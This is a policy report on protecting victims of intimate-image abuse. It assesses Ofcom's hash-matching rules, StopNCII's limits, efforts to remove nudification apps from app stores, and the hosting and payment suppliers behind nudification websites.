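Until 2026, companies joined voluntarily. On 18 May 2026 Ofcom decided that many services should use hash matching for intimate images, for reasons given in its *Statement* (2026). The measure came into force on 30 September. It applies to services that let users share pictures and carry a high risk of this abuse, if they are mainly pornographic, store or share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly users in Britain. It also applies to medium-risk services that Ofcom classes as large.

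Companies may choose another method, but they must prove that it curbs the abuse equally well. A company that breaches its legal duties risks a fine of up to 10% of its global annual revenue, as Ofcom (2026) warned three weeks before the deadline.

Ofcom argues that some companies already use hash matching, that the evidence suggests it detects these images effectively, and that wider use would reduce how many people share and see them. The first two claims are fairly well supported. Besides the confirmed matches, OnlyFans blocked dozens of attempted uploads within weeks of connecting to StopNCII. Connecting took about 80 hours of engineering, and upkeep takes four or five hours a month. So the method finds copies and takes a large company little work. The claim that wider use would reduce abuse overall is a prediction. Ofcom's announcement doesn't estimate the size of the reduction, and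 nobody seems to have measured one.

Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) sets out the rules. A company should check the public pictures and videos already on its service within a reasonable time, and new ones before users can see them or as soon as practicable afterwards. It should use perceptual hashing, unless its hash list does not allow this for video, in which case it can use exact hashing for video. That exception fits StopNCII's use of MD5, so a company can comply fully and still miss a trimmed video.

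SWGfL had objected to another phrase when Ofcom consulted on the plan in 2025. Companies need to use hash matching only "where technically feasible", and the charity warned that they would decide for themselves whether it was. They could then claim to be following the code without offering any other protection. SWGfL wanted companies to prove such claims with test results and a record of the alternatives they had tried, and wanted Ofcom to review the claims every six to nine months. The final draft keeps the phrase. SWGfL's *Ofcom Recommends StopNCII.org Within Improved Illegal Content Codes*, published after the decision, still "strongly" welcomed the measure. The charity has an interest in the measure, because Ofcom names its tool as the standard that other lists must equal, and participating companies pay to connect to it.

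According to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), the regulator had contacted 25 high-risk services by 26 October. Several were installing StopNCII, and several other services had blocked visitors from Britain. Ofcom was also investigating the providers of two pornographic sites.

The measure can help the student even though she does not live in Britain. It covers public content that British users might come across, which includes most public posts on a global platform, wherever the uploader and the victim live. StopNCII does not record nationality, so a site that uses its whole list will block her picture just as it would a British woman's. If a site blocks British visitors instead, she gains no protection.

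Large search engines will face a similar measure, according to Digital Watch's *UK proposes hash-matching rules to combat intimate image abuse in search results*. SWGfL would like search companies to go further and send the address of every matching page to a planned clearing centre, which would ask the website's host to remove the picture itself.

### Pictures that never reach the list

A victim can only hash a picture she has. Zoe Watts and Amanda Stanhope, whose former partners raped them while they were unconscious, say men filmed or photographed the abuse without their knowledge. According to STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, Watts said that Ofcom's measure does not cover women in that position, some of whom now search the internet for pictures that may not exist. Synthetic images make the problem worse because the abuser needs only a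 photograph from a public profile, and SWGfL accepts that victims of fakes often have no copy to hash.

The best answer to this is to let others add hashes. Where Ofcom's measure applies, a company that learns of an abusive picture missing from its lists should take reasonable steps to add it. StopNCII has been testing a system in which platforms and trusted NGOs share hashes of pictures they have confirmed. If that works, anyone who reports the fake to one participating platform could get it blocked on the others without the student ever having to look at it.

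Sharing hashes in this way does not help against new pictures. The classmate can make another fake within minutes, and each one needs its own hash. The list therefore works best against an unchanged picture that keeps circulating, such as a fake that strangers repost for years after the man who made it has lost interest. It does much less against an abuser who is still making new fakes.

Private messages are the largest gap for the student. Most messaging services encrypt what people send, so the companies cannot check it against a list of hashes. StopNCII covers only public posts, and Ofcom's measure covers only content communicated publicly. Ofcom's measure would probably apply to an open channel with thousands of followers on a messaging app, but not to the group chat in which her picture appeared. The hash can stop the picture from spreading to Instagram, but it cannot remove copies from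 her classmates' phones.

StopNCII accepts only nude, partly nude or sexual images, and its *FAQ* refers people with other "culturally sensitive" pictures to local support organisations. This excludes the clothed photographs that men use to threaten many Pakistani women, even when such a picture puts them in danger.

### Altered copies

A copy of a listed picture can still go undetected if someone changes it enough. Cropping and filters may defeat StopNCII's hashes, and the *FAQ* tells victims to hash the altered version separately. Most people who repost a picture presumably don't edit it to avoid detection, but screenshots, borders and captions change it too.

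Deliberate evasion is harder to stop. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer perceptual hashes, which use neural networks instead of a fixed formula, on three sets of images. An attacker who knew everything about the system could escape a match with changes too small to notice in 98.6% of attempts on average. An attacker who could not see inside it succeeded in 20.6%. These percentages may not carry over to PDQ and PhotoDNA, which work differently. But PDQ's code is public, so a skilled attacker would be closer to having full knowledge of the system than to having none.

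The same researchers then built a two-part defence. Before an image goes online, its owner adds a faint pattern that makes later copies easier to recognise. When someone uploads a picture, the platform makes many slightly noisy versions of it and of the original, compares them in pairs and takes the majority verdict. The defence cut the informed attacker's success rate to 11.8% and the other attacker's to 1.3%. It also mathematically guarantees that no change below a certain small total size can turn a match into a miss.

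Very little of this would help the student. The abuser publishes the synthetic image, and he will not add a protective pattern to it. The comparison step needs the original picture, but StopNCII holds only its code. A platform could keep the pictures from confirmed matches for this purpose, but it would then be storing victims' images, which the scheme exists to avoid. The victim's phone could perhaps compute codes for several altered versions of the picture before it sends anything. That would preserve her privacy and catch more cropped copies, although a determined attacker could still get some altered copies past the matching.

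Platforms can also use a looser threshold. Accepting differences of up to 60 bits, for example, would catch more altered copies but also flag more innocent pictures. Software that recognises nudity could then discard flagged pictures that contain none, leaving staff with fewer to check. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) allows for this, since a company that uses other technology to verify matches may need less human review. This filtering works well on a general social network, but it would remove almost nothing on a pornographic site, where nearly every upload contains nudity.

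Such software cannot replace the list either. It can recognise a nude body, but it cannot determine whether the woman agreed to the picture. The hash supplies that information, because the person in the picture has declared that she did not. This problem does not arise with children, who cannot consent. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) of 16 November recommends tools that detect previously unidentified child abuse images. Ofcom will consult next spring on tools for a wider range of harms, and it has not yet settled how they would assess consent between adults.

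### How the gaps multiply

The scheme stops an upload only if somebody has already hashed that particular picture, the upload goes to a platform that checks the list, and the software recognises the copy. The share of uploads it stops is therefore the product of the shares that meet each condition in turn.

Nobody has measured these proportions for synthetic intimate images, so the figures below are guesses to illustrate the calculation. Suppose that hashes exist for 30% of the pictures people try to share, that 40% of sharing goes through public parts of participating services, and that the software recognises 80% of copies. The scheme then blocks 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 9.6% of attempts.

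| Change | Hashed | Goes to a participating service | Recognised | Blocked, out of 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 40% | 80% | 96 |
| Better hashes | 30% | 40% | 95% | 114 |
| More services join | 30% | 70% | 80% | 168 |
| Platforms and NGOs add hashes too | 60% | 40% | 80% | 192 |
| All three | 60% | 70% | 95% | 399 |

On these guesses, even a perfect hash would block only 120 attempts in 1,000. Recognition is already the strongest of the three links, so improving it gains the least. The robustness research addresses a real weakness, but an ordinary abuser is much more likely to get past the list because nobody hashed the picture or he used a private chat. The order would change if most uploaders began deliberately altering their pictures, as organised sellers might.

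The calculation is also rough because the shares probably depend on each other. A victim is more likely to find out about a picture, and so to hash it, if it appeared on a large public platform. Those platforms are also the ones that check the list, so the true figure could be higher than the product. Attempts also differ in how much harm they do, and blocking one upload to a public page with 50,000 followers may prevent more harm than blocking a hundred uploads that nobody would have seen.

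### Wrong matches and false submissions

StopNCII never receives the pictures, so it cannot check them. Someone could falsely declare that a news photograph, a rival's advertisement or a politician's portrait is an intimate picture of themselves to try to get platforms to block it. The only initial safeguards are a set of questions and a few declarations.

The main safeguard is the review when a picture first matches. Under Ofcom's measure, a company should treat a match with an unverified hash only as a reason for suspicion and review the picture. If the reviewer sees a portrait of a politician, the picture stays up. Once the company has confirmed a match, it may take down later copies automatically if it trusts its technology enough.

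A false alarm can also mean that the software confused two different pictures. The hash on the list may then be correct, and deleting it would leave a real victim unprotected. Under Ofcom's text, when a reviewer finds that a picture flagged by a perceptual hash is harmless, the company should remove the hash from the list only if it is identical to the picture's own hash, or if there is another good reason to think it is wrong. Identical hashes mean that somebody almost certainly submitted that very picture, while a match between hashes that differ by 20 bits may be a coincidence.

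SWGfL told Ofcom that there was no evidence of malicious use or of systematic false matches, and that no partner had complained about them. This is encouraging, but SWGfL runs the scheme, so its account is not independent. Outsiders cannot inspect the pictures behind the hashes. False submissions might also become more tempting as more platforms join, because each submission would reach more of them.

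Mistakes harm uploaders too. In its guidance, Ofcom asks companies to consider whether a wrong decision would cut off someone's account or income, and how quickly they could reverse it. Small platforms have fewer people to check matches, so SWGfL is introducing a label for hashes that a platform or trusted NGO has confirmed, which would let small companies act on those first. But confirmation takes time, so a victim whose picture spreads in the first hours would have less protection on those sites.

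### What a victim needs

StopNCII needs nothing from the student's local police. It does not report cases to any police force, and a victim anywhere in the world can use it, whether or not her country has a law against the abuse. This is a large advantage even where enforcement is strong. In 2024, 37 British police forces received 6,459 complaints about intimate image abuse, and 264 of them (about 4%) ended in a caution or a charge.

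Hashing a picture requires a phone that the victim can use in private. For a woman who shares a phone with her abuser, saving the picture to hash it may be the most dangerous part. She can delete it as soon as the hash exists, because the hash stays on the list. If she may want to prosecute later, she should first store a copy and a record of who posted it somewhere safe, since a match can take the post down. StopNCII offers to email her the case number, which is useful unless someone else reads her email. If she loses the number or the password, nobody can recover them, and she can't check or withdraw the case.

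StopNCII accepts cases only from the person in the picture, so a friend or helpline worker cannot submit it for her, but the worker can sit beside her and explain each step. According to Meta, more than 100 NGOs belong to the scheme's global network, which can offer that kind of help.

Limited English is less of an obstacle here than in many platforms' reporting systems. The home page, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, offers 34 language settings, among them Arabic, Bangla, Hindi, Urdu, Khmer, Igbo and Nigerian Pidgin. Sinhala, Tamil, Hausa and Swahili are missing, so a woman in rural Sri Lanka or northern Nigeria may still need someone to translate. Organisations in both countries endorse the tool on the site, including the Women Initiative for Sustainable Empowerment and Equality, which works with lesbian, bisexual, queer, trans and intersex people in northern Nigeria and describes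 the sharing of intimate images as one of the most common forms of violence they face.

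## Does removing nudification apps from app stores reduce their use?

A hash can only block an image that already exists, while removing a nudification app from a store takes away a tool a classmate might have used to make one. Apple and Google, which run the two main phone app stores, both ban these apps. In 2026 they removed dozens of them, often after a researcher, journalist or public official sent them a list. But no study appears to have measured whether people made fewer synthetic intimate images afterwards, and the evidence mostly shows which apps people could still find.

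### How an app gets into a store and out of it

To list an app in Apple's or Google's store, a developer opens an account, submits the app and describes what it does. The company reviews the app before publishing it. Google Play bans apps that claim to undress people, even as a prank. Apple long relied on a broader ban on overtly sexual or pornographic material.

An app's age rating depends largely on what its developer says about it. A developer who doesn't disclose an app's sexual features can get it rated as suitable for children, and parental controls then let it through. Google says an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings in its store.

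People usually find apps by searching the store. Both stores suggest search terms as the user types and sell advertisements that appear among the results. They also take up to 30% of what users pay inside an app, so they earn money from a nudification app until they remove it.

Removing an app from a store stops new downloads there but does not delete it from phones that already have it. In October 2026, researchers found that apps the two companies had removed still worked on their test phones. If the classmate installed the tool last month, he can keep using it until the developer's server shuts down. Google already disables some malicious software on people's phones through its built-in scanner, so it could probably do more than remove the app's page.

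Apple's and Google's decisions matter because few people get apps from anywhere but their stores. Apple reports more than a billion App Store users in its *Directrices de App Review* (2025), the Spanish edition of its rules for developers. In most countries iPhone owners have no other ordinary source of apps. Google Play comes with most Android phones sold outside China. Either company can therefore decide in California to remove a tool from its store in Lagos or Dhaka, without a request from the police there.

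The companies also have power over developers whom those police cannot reach. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) tested 70 Android apps that put one person's face on another's body for *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*. Thirteen of the developers gave addresses in India, ten in China and only three in the United States. Google can remove any of their apps for breaking its rules, without help from a court in the developer's country.

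### Three investigations in ten months

The Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates large technology companies, searched the Apple and Google app stores three times in 2026. It published the results as *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* (January), *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* (April) and *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (October).

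| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the group looked | Terms such as "nudify" and "undress", plus a list from the broadcaster CNBC | Seven search terms, first 10 apps for each | 14 search terms, first 15 apps for each |
| Apps it counted | 55 on Google Play and 47 in the App Store, with 38 in both | 20 of 49 on Google Play and 18 of 46 in the App Store | 135 across both stores |
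| Total downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Total revenue | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |
| Removed afterwards | 31 by Google, 27 or 28 by Apple | 7 by Google, 15 by Apple | Some by both |

The testers uploaded AI-generated pictures of clothed women who do not exist and asked each app to undress them or, in face-swap apps, to put their faces on naked bodies. In January and April they used only free features, and they counted some paid apps because the home screen displayed sexual templates. The January count also included apps that would undress a woman only as far as a bikini. The figures are therefore the number of apps that seemed to break the stores' rules, which is higher than the number that could make a nude picture.

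In April, search suggestions in the App Store led the testers to nine more nudification apps, and those on Google Play led them to two. In three of the seven App Store searches, the first result was an advertisement for such an app. The October test used four accounts for an invented 13-year-old American boy. All four, including two with parental controls, could download dozens of the apps, and both companies showed advertisements for them on the boy's accounts.

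After the January report, the Tech Transparency Project retested three apps that had undressed the women in its tests, and none would do so again. One refused the request outright, but all three would still put the woman in a bikini. Three apps are a small sample, but this is the most direct evidence that pressure on the stores can change what an app does. Counting only removals would leave out these changes, as well as the case of a Polish developer who released a stricter Android version after the group got in touch and asked for more time to fix the iPhone one.

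The improvement would matter less to many of the women Chayn interviewed in Pakistan, where even an ordinary photograph with a male classmate can put a woman in danger. A realistic picture of her in a bikini could do the same. Google's ban on apps that degrade or objectify people arguably covers such pictures, but one developer told the Tech Transparency Project that swimwear was not sexual content "under any standard definition".

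### What 5.5 billion downloads count

The download totals of 483 million in April and 5.5 billion in October cover different lists of apps, so they cannot show a trend. January's 102 store pages belonged to 64 different apps, which averaged about 11 million downloads each. The October apps averaged about 41 million.

The search terms probably explain much of that jump. In October the Tech Transparency Project repeated all seven of its April terms and added seven more, including "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator". The new terms bring up popular general-purpose apps that can also digitally undress people if they lack a filter. Most people who download a photo editor want it for ordinary editing. The 5.5 billion downloads equal about two-thirds of the world's population, which is an implausibly high number of people to have tried making synthetic intimate images.

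The download total for unsafe apps can depend heavily on how researchers classify a single app. The face-swap apps on Google Play that failed every test in the audit by Daffalla and colleagues had almost 60 million downloads between them, according to beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores could be used* (2026). Another Android app, with over 100 million installations, blocked three of the four test pictures, so the researchers classed it as partly safe. Counting it as unsafe would have raised the total to more than 160 million without any change in the number of pictures made.

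Download totals also cannot fall, because they count every installation since the app appeared, including those on phones whose owners deleted it the same day. An app's total would stay the same even if its removal ended all use. Apple does not publish download numbers, so the totals for its store come from an analytics company, AppMagic.

Nudification apps earned $3.9 billion, but the campaigner Sherman (2026), in the opinion piece *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, writes that Apple and Google made that amount from them. At a commission of up to 30%, the two companies' share would be at most about $1.2 billion, and much of it presumably came from people using the apps for something else.

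### Blocked words and missing apps

In March 2026, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found nudification apps in both app stores by searching for terms commonly used to promote them. In June, the same searches no longer returned those apps, and the Institute concluded that both companies had acted. Four months later, the Tech Transparency Project found 135 nudification apps in the stores.

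Blocked search words could explain the difference. In April, "nudify", "undress" and "deepnude" still brought up working apps. By October, both stores blocked those three words and "deepfake", and Apple also blocked "AI NSFW" (not safe for work), so only two of the seven April terms still worked in Apple's store and three in Google's. All seven of the added terms worked. If the companies had blocked the words before June, the apps would have disappeared from the Institute's results even if they were all still in the store.

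Removals could have had the same effect, since the companies took down 22 apps after the April report alone. A keyword search doesn't distinguish apps that were removed from apps that only became harder to find. Looking up the March apps by name in June would have shown the difference. Probably some were removed and others became harder to find. The October result shows only that people could still find many apps by searching for a more ordinary phrase.

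Blocking a search term makes these apps somewhat harder to find. A teenager who types "nudify" because he heard the word at school gets no results and may give up. Others will try "face swap", which both stores still allowed in October. The stores could hardly block that term, because many people use face-swap apps to put their own faces into film scenes or make jokes with friends.

### Apps that never call themselves nudification tools

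Daffalla and colleagues searched both stores for "face swap", collected 420 apps and found 155 that they could test. They gave each app four pairs of AI-generated pictures, each pairing a clothed person's face with a naked body. The pairs covered men and women with lighter and darker skin. Of the 155 apps, 109 (70%) made a fake nude from all four pairs, another 16 did so for at least one pair, and 30 refused all four.

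None of the 155 apps described itself as a nudification app, so neither reading their descriptions nor searching for forbidden words would identify them. Only testing what the apps do can. The 30 that refused show that an ordinary developer can install a working filter.

In Apple's store, 80% of the apps allowed all four pictures, compared with 59% on Google Play. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that Google's rules may be the reason, since Google required apps with generative AI to block forbidden content and Apple had no specific rule of that kind at the time. Other differences between the two groups of developers could also explain the gap. Apple has since changed its rules, so repeating the audit could show whether the gap has narrowed.

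Among the 16 partly safe apps, eight failed only on pictures of darker-skinned people, and three failed only on pictures of lighter-skinned people. These numbers are small, and the test used one picture for each type of person. But if the pattern holds, filters that look adequate in tests on pictures of white people would protect women in Nigeria or Bangladesh less well.

The audit also found that 43 of the 420 store pages disappeared between the first search and the test, without any campaign. Developers may have moved or withdrawn some of these apps, and the companies may have removed others. So when a company announces 30 removals, they may be ordinary turnover.

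### Apps that change after approval

A face-swap app with no filter is open to anyone who tests it. In November 2026, the magazine WIRED and AI Forensics, a nonprofit research organisation, described a network of more than 400 linked apps and web domains whose operator hid the function. The apps looked like language tutors, workout coaches or makers of pet portraits. Patel (2026), in *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds*, explains how they worked:

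1. Somebody installed the app, and it contacted the operator's server.
2. It sent the user's language, the route by which the user had reached the app, and a unique identifier.
3. The server decided whether to show the harmless features or a generator of sexual pictures and videos.

A reviewer could therefore look at the app and see only pet portraits. The researchers did not work out every condition for unlocking the hidden part, but reaching the app through a Facebook or Instagram advertisement seemed to do it. The operator could treat each app as disposable because it had others ready when a store removed one.

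*日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the research, reports that AI Forensics found records of 444 apps, of which 27 were on Google Play and 21 in the App Store on 11 September. The network had been publishing for about a year. If the operator had released all 444 at an even pace, that would be between eight and nine a week, and with 48 on sale at one time, each would have lasted five or six weeks on average. This estimate is rough because the pace was uneven and some of the apps may never have passed review.

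The 27 apps on Google Play had just over 350,000 downloads, a tiny fraction of the billions in the October report. But people who had clicked on a sexual advertisement presumably knew what they wanted, so a far larger share of these downloads probably led to abuse. The templates included rape scenes. The 350,000 downloads could therefore be a better measure of harm than the billions.

Google had already removed most of the apps when WIRED contacted it. Apple removed 19 after WIRED sent it the web domains. Similar apps were still appearing as the investigation ended.

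Apple said that the apps complied with its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers later changed the website from which each app took its content (Gangwar, 2026, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*). The researchers found something slightly different, and the difference affects what would work. If a developer replaces the content for everybody, Apple can catch it by opening the app again a week later. If the server shows the sexual version only to selected people, an Apple employee who downloads the app in the usual way will see pet portraits every time.

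In an older version of the trick, which needed no special server, developers advertised apps that looked innocent in Apple's store on Facebook and Instagram as a way to remove women's clothes. Context, a news outlet, found four such apps. Reading the advertisements would have exposed them.

### Apple's new rule, and what it leaves out

On 16 October 2026, two and a half weeks before WIRED published its findings, Apple changed its App Store guidelines. *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026) describes two main changes. Apps that host users' content must now prevent and remove intimate images made without consent, including those made with AI. A new rule also bans apps that hide a harmful function until after review, and developers who break it can lose their accounts as well as the app.

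Apple acknowledged in the same announcement that its rules already banned hidden features. Tsai (2026), who develops software for Apple's computers, argues in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* that stricter rules do little because app review cannot prevent this kind of deception and can only punish it later. Tsai has a point about the rule on hidden functions, but the other change may do more because it makes any app without a filter a clear violation, even if its developer never intended it for abuse, and reviewers can check for a filter with a test picture.

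To find hidden functions, Apple and Google would have to test apps as customers would, after approving them. Suppose a server shows the sexual version to a random 5% of new users. Thirty separate installations would have a 79% chance of revealing it. If the server shows it only to people who come from a certain advertisement, testers would not find it by installing the app directly from the store, but might find it with one installation through the advertisement. Testers therefore need to follow the advertisements that lead to an app, using ordinary phones that the operator cannot recognise as Apple's or Google's.

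The companies could also look for warning signs they can detect without seeing the hidden version. An app that starts loading its content from a new web address soon after approval deserves another look, although many honest apps do this too. AI Forensics connected the 444 apps partly through the settings of their websites. Apple and Google have more information, including who registered each account and where its earnings go. Customers sometimes warn them too. A Google Play reviewer had written that one app in the network, with over 100,000 downloads, contained templates for making sexual images of children and did not check ages.

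Faster detection would help even if the operator kept publishing at the same rate. On the rough estimate above, finding each app after one week would cut the number on sale at a time from 48 to about nine. The operator would need new accounts more often and would have less time to earn back the cost of each app.

Stricter policing of app stores also produces mistakes. Tsai quotes Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of Apple's app review, who says the company has been closing developers' accounts with no apparent oversight since about the middle of 2026. In one case, the developer of an AI photo app received a notice of misleading behaviour that named no app, version or date. Shoemaker says a separate fraud team used to handle such terminations, and only for real fraud. This is one former manager's view, but a developer in Vietnam or Pakistan who wrongly lost an account would find it about as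 hard to challenge a company in California as victims in those countries do.

### Who sends the lists

Google says it has deleted "hundreds" of apps with nudifying features, so some enforcement happens without a public scandal. But many of the removals that outsiders can check followed a list from the Tech Transparency Project or a news organisation. In July 2026, the list came from San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, whose office has also sued the operators of nudification websites. He demanded that Apple remove eight apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify apps* (2026).

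California law makes it an offence to knowingly help, or recklessly assist, the making of such images. In 2025 the state also gave victims the right to sue companies that do so. The letters warned Apple and Google of civil penalties and asked them to contact the city within 28 days, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026). Apple said it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts. Google said it had removed all five, MacRumors (2026) reported.

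Thirteen apps is few compared with the 135 found three months later. Still, this is an unusual way to help victims in other countries. Apple and Google are based in California, so a city official there can threaten them with penalties that a prosecutor in Dhaka could not realistically impose. If the companies remove the apps from every national store, students in Bangladesh benefit from a law that their own country has not passed.

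Stores can also pressure a company without removing its app. Apple threatened to remove Grok, according to AppleInsider's *Deepfake nonconsensual porn apps are advertising in the App Store*, and by April the app was refusing the Tech Transparency Project's requests to undress women. Regulators in several places had opened investigations in the meantime, so it is unclear how much Apple's threat contributed.

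### Outside the United States and Britain

The October accounts belonged to a fictional American boy, and all 14 search terms were in English. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue concentrated on Britain. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether searching the stores for the Urdu, Hindi or Hausa word for "undress" still brings up apps. Another reason for such tests is that the hidden network's server received each user's language and could have shown different content to speakers of different languages.

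It is also unclear whether the 2026 removals took effect everywhere. Apple and Google can withdraw an app from one country's store or from all of them, and they have not specified which they did in their published statements on these removals. An app that breaks the worldwide rules presumably disappears worldwide, and a developer who loses an account loses every listing. A removal that answers a complaint under one country's law could be narrower. Anyone could check by looking up the removed apps in 20 national stores, which would be an inexpensive and useful study.

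People can also get apps from outside the stores. Android phones can install an app from a file sent in a chat or posted on a website. In the European Union, Apple lets developers offer iPhone apps through other marketplaces or their own sites, according to its *App Review Guidelines*. None of the 2026 investigations measured how many people install nudification tools in these ways. The gap is probably widest in countries such as India, Nigeria and Pakistan, where most people use Android. Even the published figures on the hidden network are not broken down by country. 林 notes that the number of people affected in Taiwan is unknown.

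Nudification websites run in any phone's browser, so users often don't need to install an app. The sites the Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified attract over 40 million visitors a month. In its guidelines, Apple tells developers that they can always use the open internet for anything its store won't accept.

### Does extra effort put people off?

The argument for removal is that some people would not bother to look elsewhere. An app store offers a tool that seems safe, installs in seconds and takes payment through an account the user already has. Of the face-swap apps that failed every test, 56% required a purchase, at an average of about $5.50. Store users can approve that payment with a fingerprint, while a website may require them to give card details to strangers or buy cryptocurrency. A 14-year-old acting on a dare may not get that far, and may have lost interest by the next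 day.

Removal also doesn't require the victim to find the picture, prove that it is abuse or approach anyone, and it protects women who will never know that somebody looked for such an app. Few other measures available in a country with weak enforcement can do that.

Chad Steel, who led the George Mason University survey of 557 American teenagers, is more doubtful. More than half of them said they had used a nudification tool to make at least one image of themselves or someone else. Steel told Bloomberg that many teenagers already know how to reach such tools through websites or messaging apps, so action by app stores may have limited impact (*Instagram, Facebook Ran AI 'Nudify' Ads from China, Report Says*, Daily Herald). The stores do have some influence over messaging apps, because the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that most of the Telegram bots that make these images accept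 a virtual currency that people can buy through Apple or Google.

Two unknown numbers would settle the disagreement: the share of synthetic intimate images made with store apps, and the share of that activity that would move elsewhere if the apps were removed. If store apps account for 30% of the images and 60% of their use moves to websites and bots, perfect removal would cut the total by 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%. If store apps account for only 10% and 90% of their use moves, the cut would be 1%. Steel's remark suggests that the second case is closer to the truth for American teenagers. That may not hold for first-time users in countries where fewer people have heard of the websites, but nobody has studied this.

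When Apple and Google remove an app at different times, researchers can test whether removal reduces use. In January, Android Authority noticed that Apple had removed one of the apps while Google still offered it. Researchers could have compared iPhone and Android owners in the same country before and after Apple's removal, counting their use of websites and bots as well as apps. If removal works, total use should have fallen further among iPhone owners than among Android owners. The same comparison is possible whenever one company acts weeks before the other, but no published study seems to have made it.

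## What happens when nudification websites and forums lose the companies that serve them?

A nudification website depends on other companies, although Apple and Google cannot remove it as they can remove an app. The operator rents servers and registers a web address. Most operators use a content delivery network, which speeds up the pages and absorbs attacks. Many let visitors log in with a Google account. Customers arrive through search engines, advertisements or paid promoters, and someone has to process their payments.

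Any of these suppliers can enforce its terms of service and stop serving the operator. It does not need the operator's real name or a request from police in the student's country, because the site's front page usually shows what the site is for. But the supplier has to be willing to act, and the operator can look for a replacement.

Many members of Reddit's banned deepfake forum moved to MrDeepFakes, a site where people posted and traded fake videos and helped each other make them. It closed in May 2025 because, according to its closing notice, a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and lost data made it impossible to continue. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, measured what then happened on three other forums.

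### How researchers studied the sites

*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 nudification websites in July 2024. The researchers collected names from NGOs and from articles ranking the "top" tools until they found no new ones. This gave them 24 sites, but four had disappeared before the final check. They clicked through each site as a customer would but, for ethical reasons, uploaded no pictures. Of the 20 sites, 19 specialised in undressing women, and only half mentioned that users needed the pictured person's consent. Five let their best-paying customers connect their own software to the service, so a customer could open another nudification site without building the technology.

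In July 2025 the researcher Lakatos reviewed 85 nudification sites for the news publication Indicator and inspected their source code. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. Indicator put the industry's turnover at more than $36 million, according to Ding and colleagues.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue assembled the largest sample, the 181 sites already mentioned. Its researchers searched Google, Bing and Yahoo, followed links from the results and from social media posts, and checked each site by hand. They then automatically collected technical records for all 181 and investigated 28 of the busier ones in a browser, following the payment pages and company details.

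Google's log-in appeared on 12 of the 20 sites in the first study and 53 of the 85 in the second. Indicator (2025) found it on six of ten leading sites that autumn. The share was 60% to 62% each time, with no sign that Google was withdrawing the service.

### Why the visitor figures do not form a trend

The published traffic totals do not form a series. The network-analysis company Graphika counted 24 million visitors in September 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Puglielli and Craanen (2025), in *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, counted 20.7 million visits in May 2025. Indicator counted over 10 million that October, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 40.1 million visitors a month soon afterwards. Read as a series, the last three totals would mean that use halved in five months and then quadrupled.

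| Source | Sites | Period | Unit | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune, from Graphika | 34 | September 2023 | Unique visitors | 24 million |
| Puglielli and Craanen | 31 | May 2025 | Visits | 20.7 million |
| Indicator | 10 leading sites | October 2025 | Visits | Over 10 million |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | 181 | December 2025 to March 2026 | Unique visitors | 40.1 million |
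| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | 10 busiest of the 181 | December 2025 to February 2026 | Visits | About 54 million |

A man who opens one site on five days makes five visits but is one unique visitor. If he tries three sites in a month, he probably counts as three unique visitors when the sites' totals are added together. The choice of sites affects traffic totals even more, and the totals for two lists of ten leading sites, a few months apart, differ by a factor of five. The Institute's list includes face-swap tools and general image editors without safeguards, and many of their visitors may want something harmless. The traffic numbers are also model estimates, and the Institute had none for 21 of its 181 sites.

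The closest thing to trend data comes from one source, Indicator, which found that visits to the ten leading sites it tracked rose 4% in six months. One of the best-known sites received more than twice its earlier monthly average. The figures are modelled, so the 4% rise could be noise, but a large fall is unlikely, even though MrDeepFakes closed during those six months.

### Hosting, web addresses and log-ins

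The sites share a few suppliers. Of the 181 sites in the sample, Cloudflare delivers 104 and Vercel, another American company, hosts or delivers 28, so the two serve nearly three-quarters. One registrar, Namecheap, supplied 65 of the web addresses. The Institute found no sign that these companies knew which customers were nudification sites.

An operator who loses one of these companies can quickly move to another, because the sites use standard components that run almost anywhere. Many operators also keep spare addresses. Among the 28 sites it studied closely, the Institute found at least 12 groups of addresses with identical icon files, which suggests common ownership. If a host closes one address, visitors may therefore move to another site in the same group.

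Tracing a site's owner is much harder than finding its supplier. Privacy services hide the registered owner of 80% of the web addresses. One of the busiest sites has company registrations in England and Belize, while its terms of service are under Estonian law. An investigator in Dhaka might need help from three foreign governments, but the site's content delivery company can stop serving it just by closing its account.

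Ending Google log-ins would do less to disrupt these sites. Visitors could register with an email address instead, and four of the 20 sites in the study by Gibson and colleagues generated images without requiring a log-in. Still, a familiar Google button makes a dubious site look trustworthy, so removing it might put off a nervous first-time user.

### Search engines

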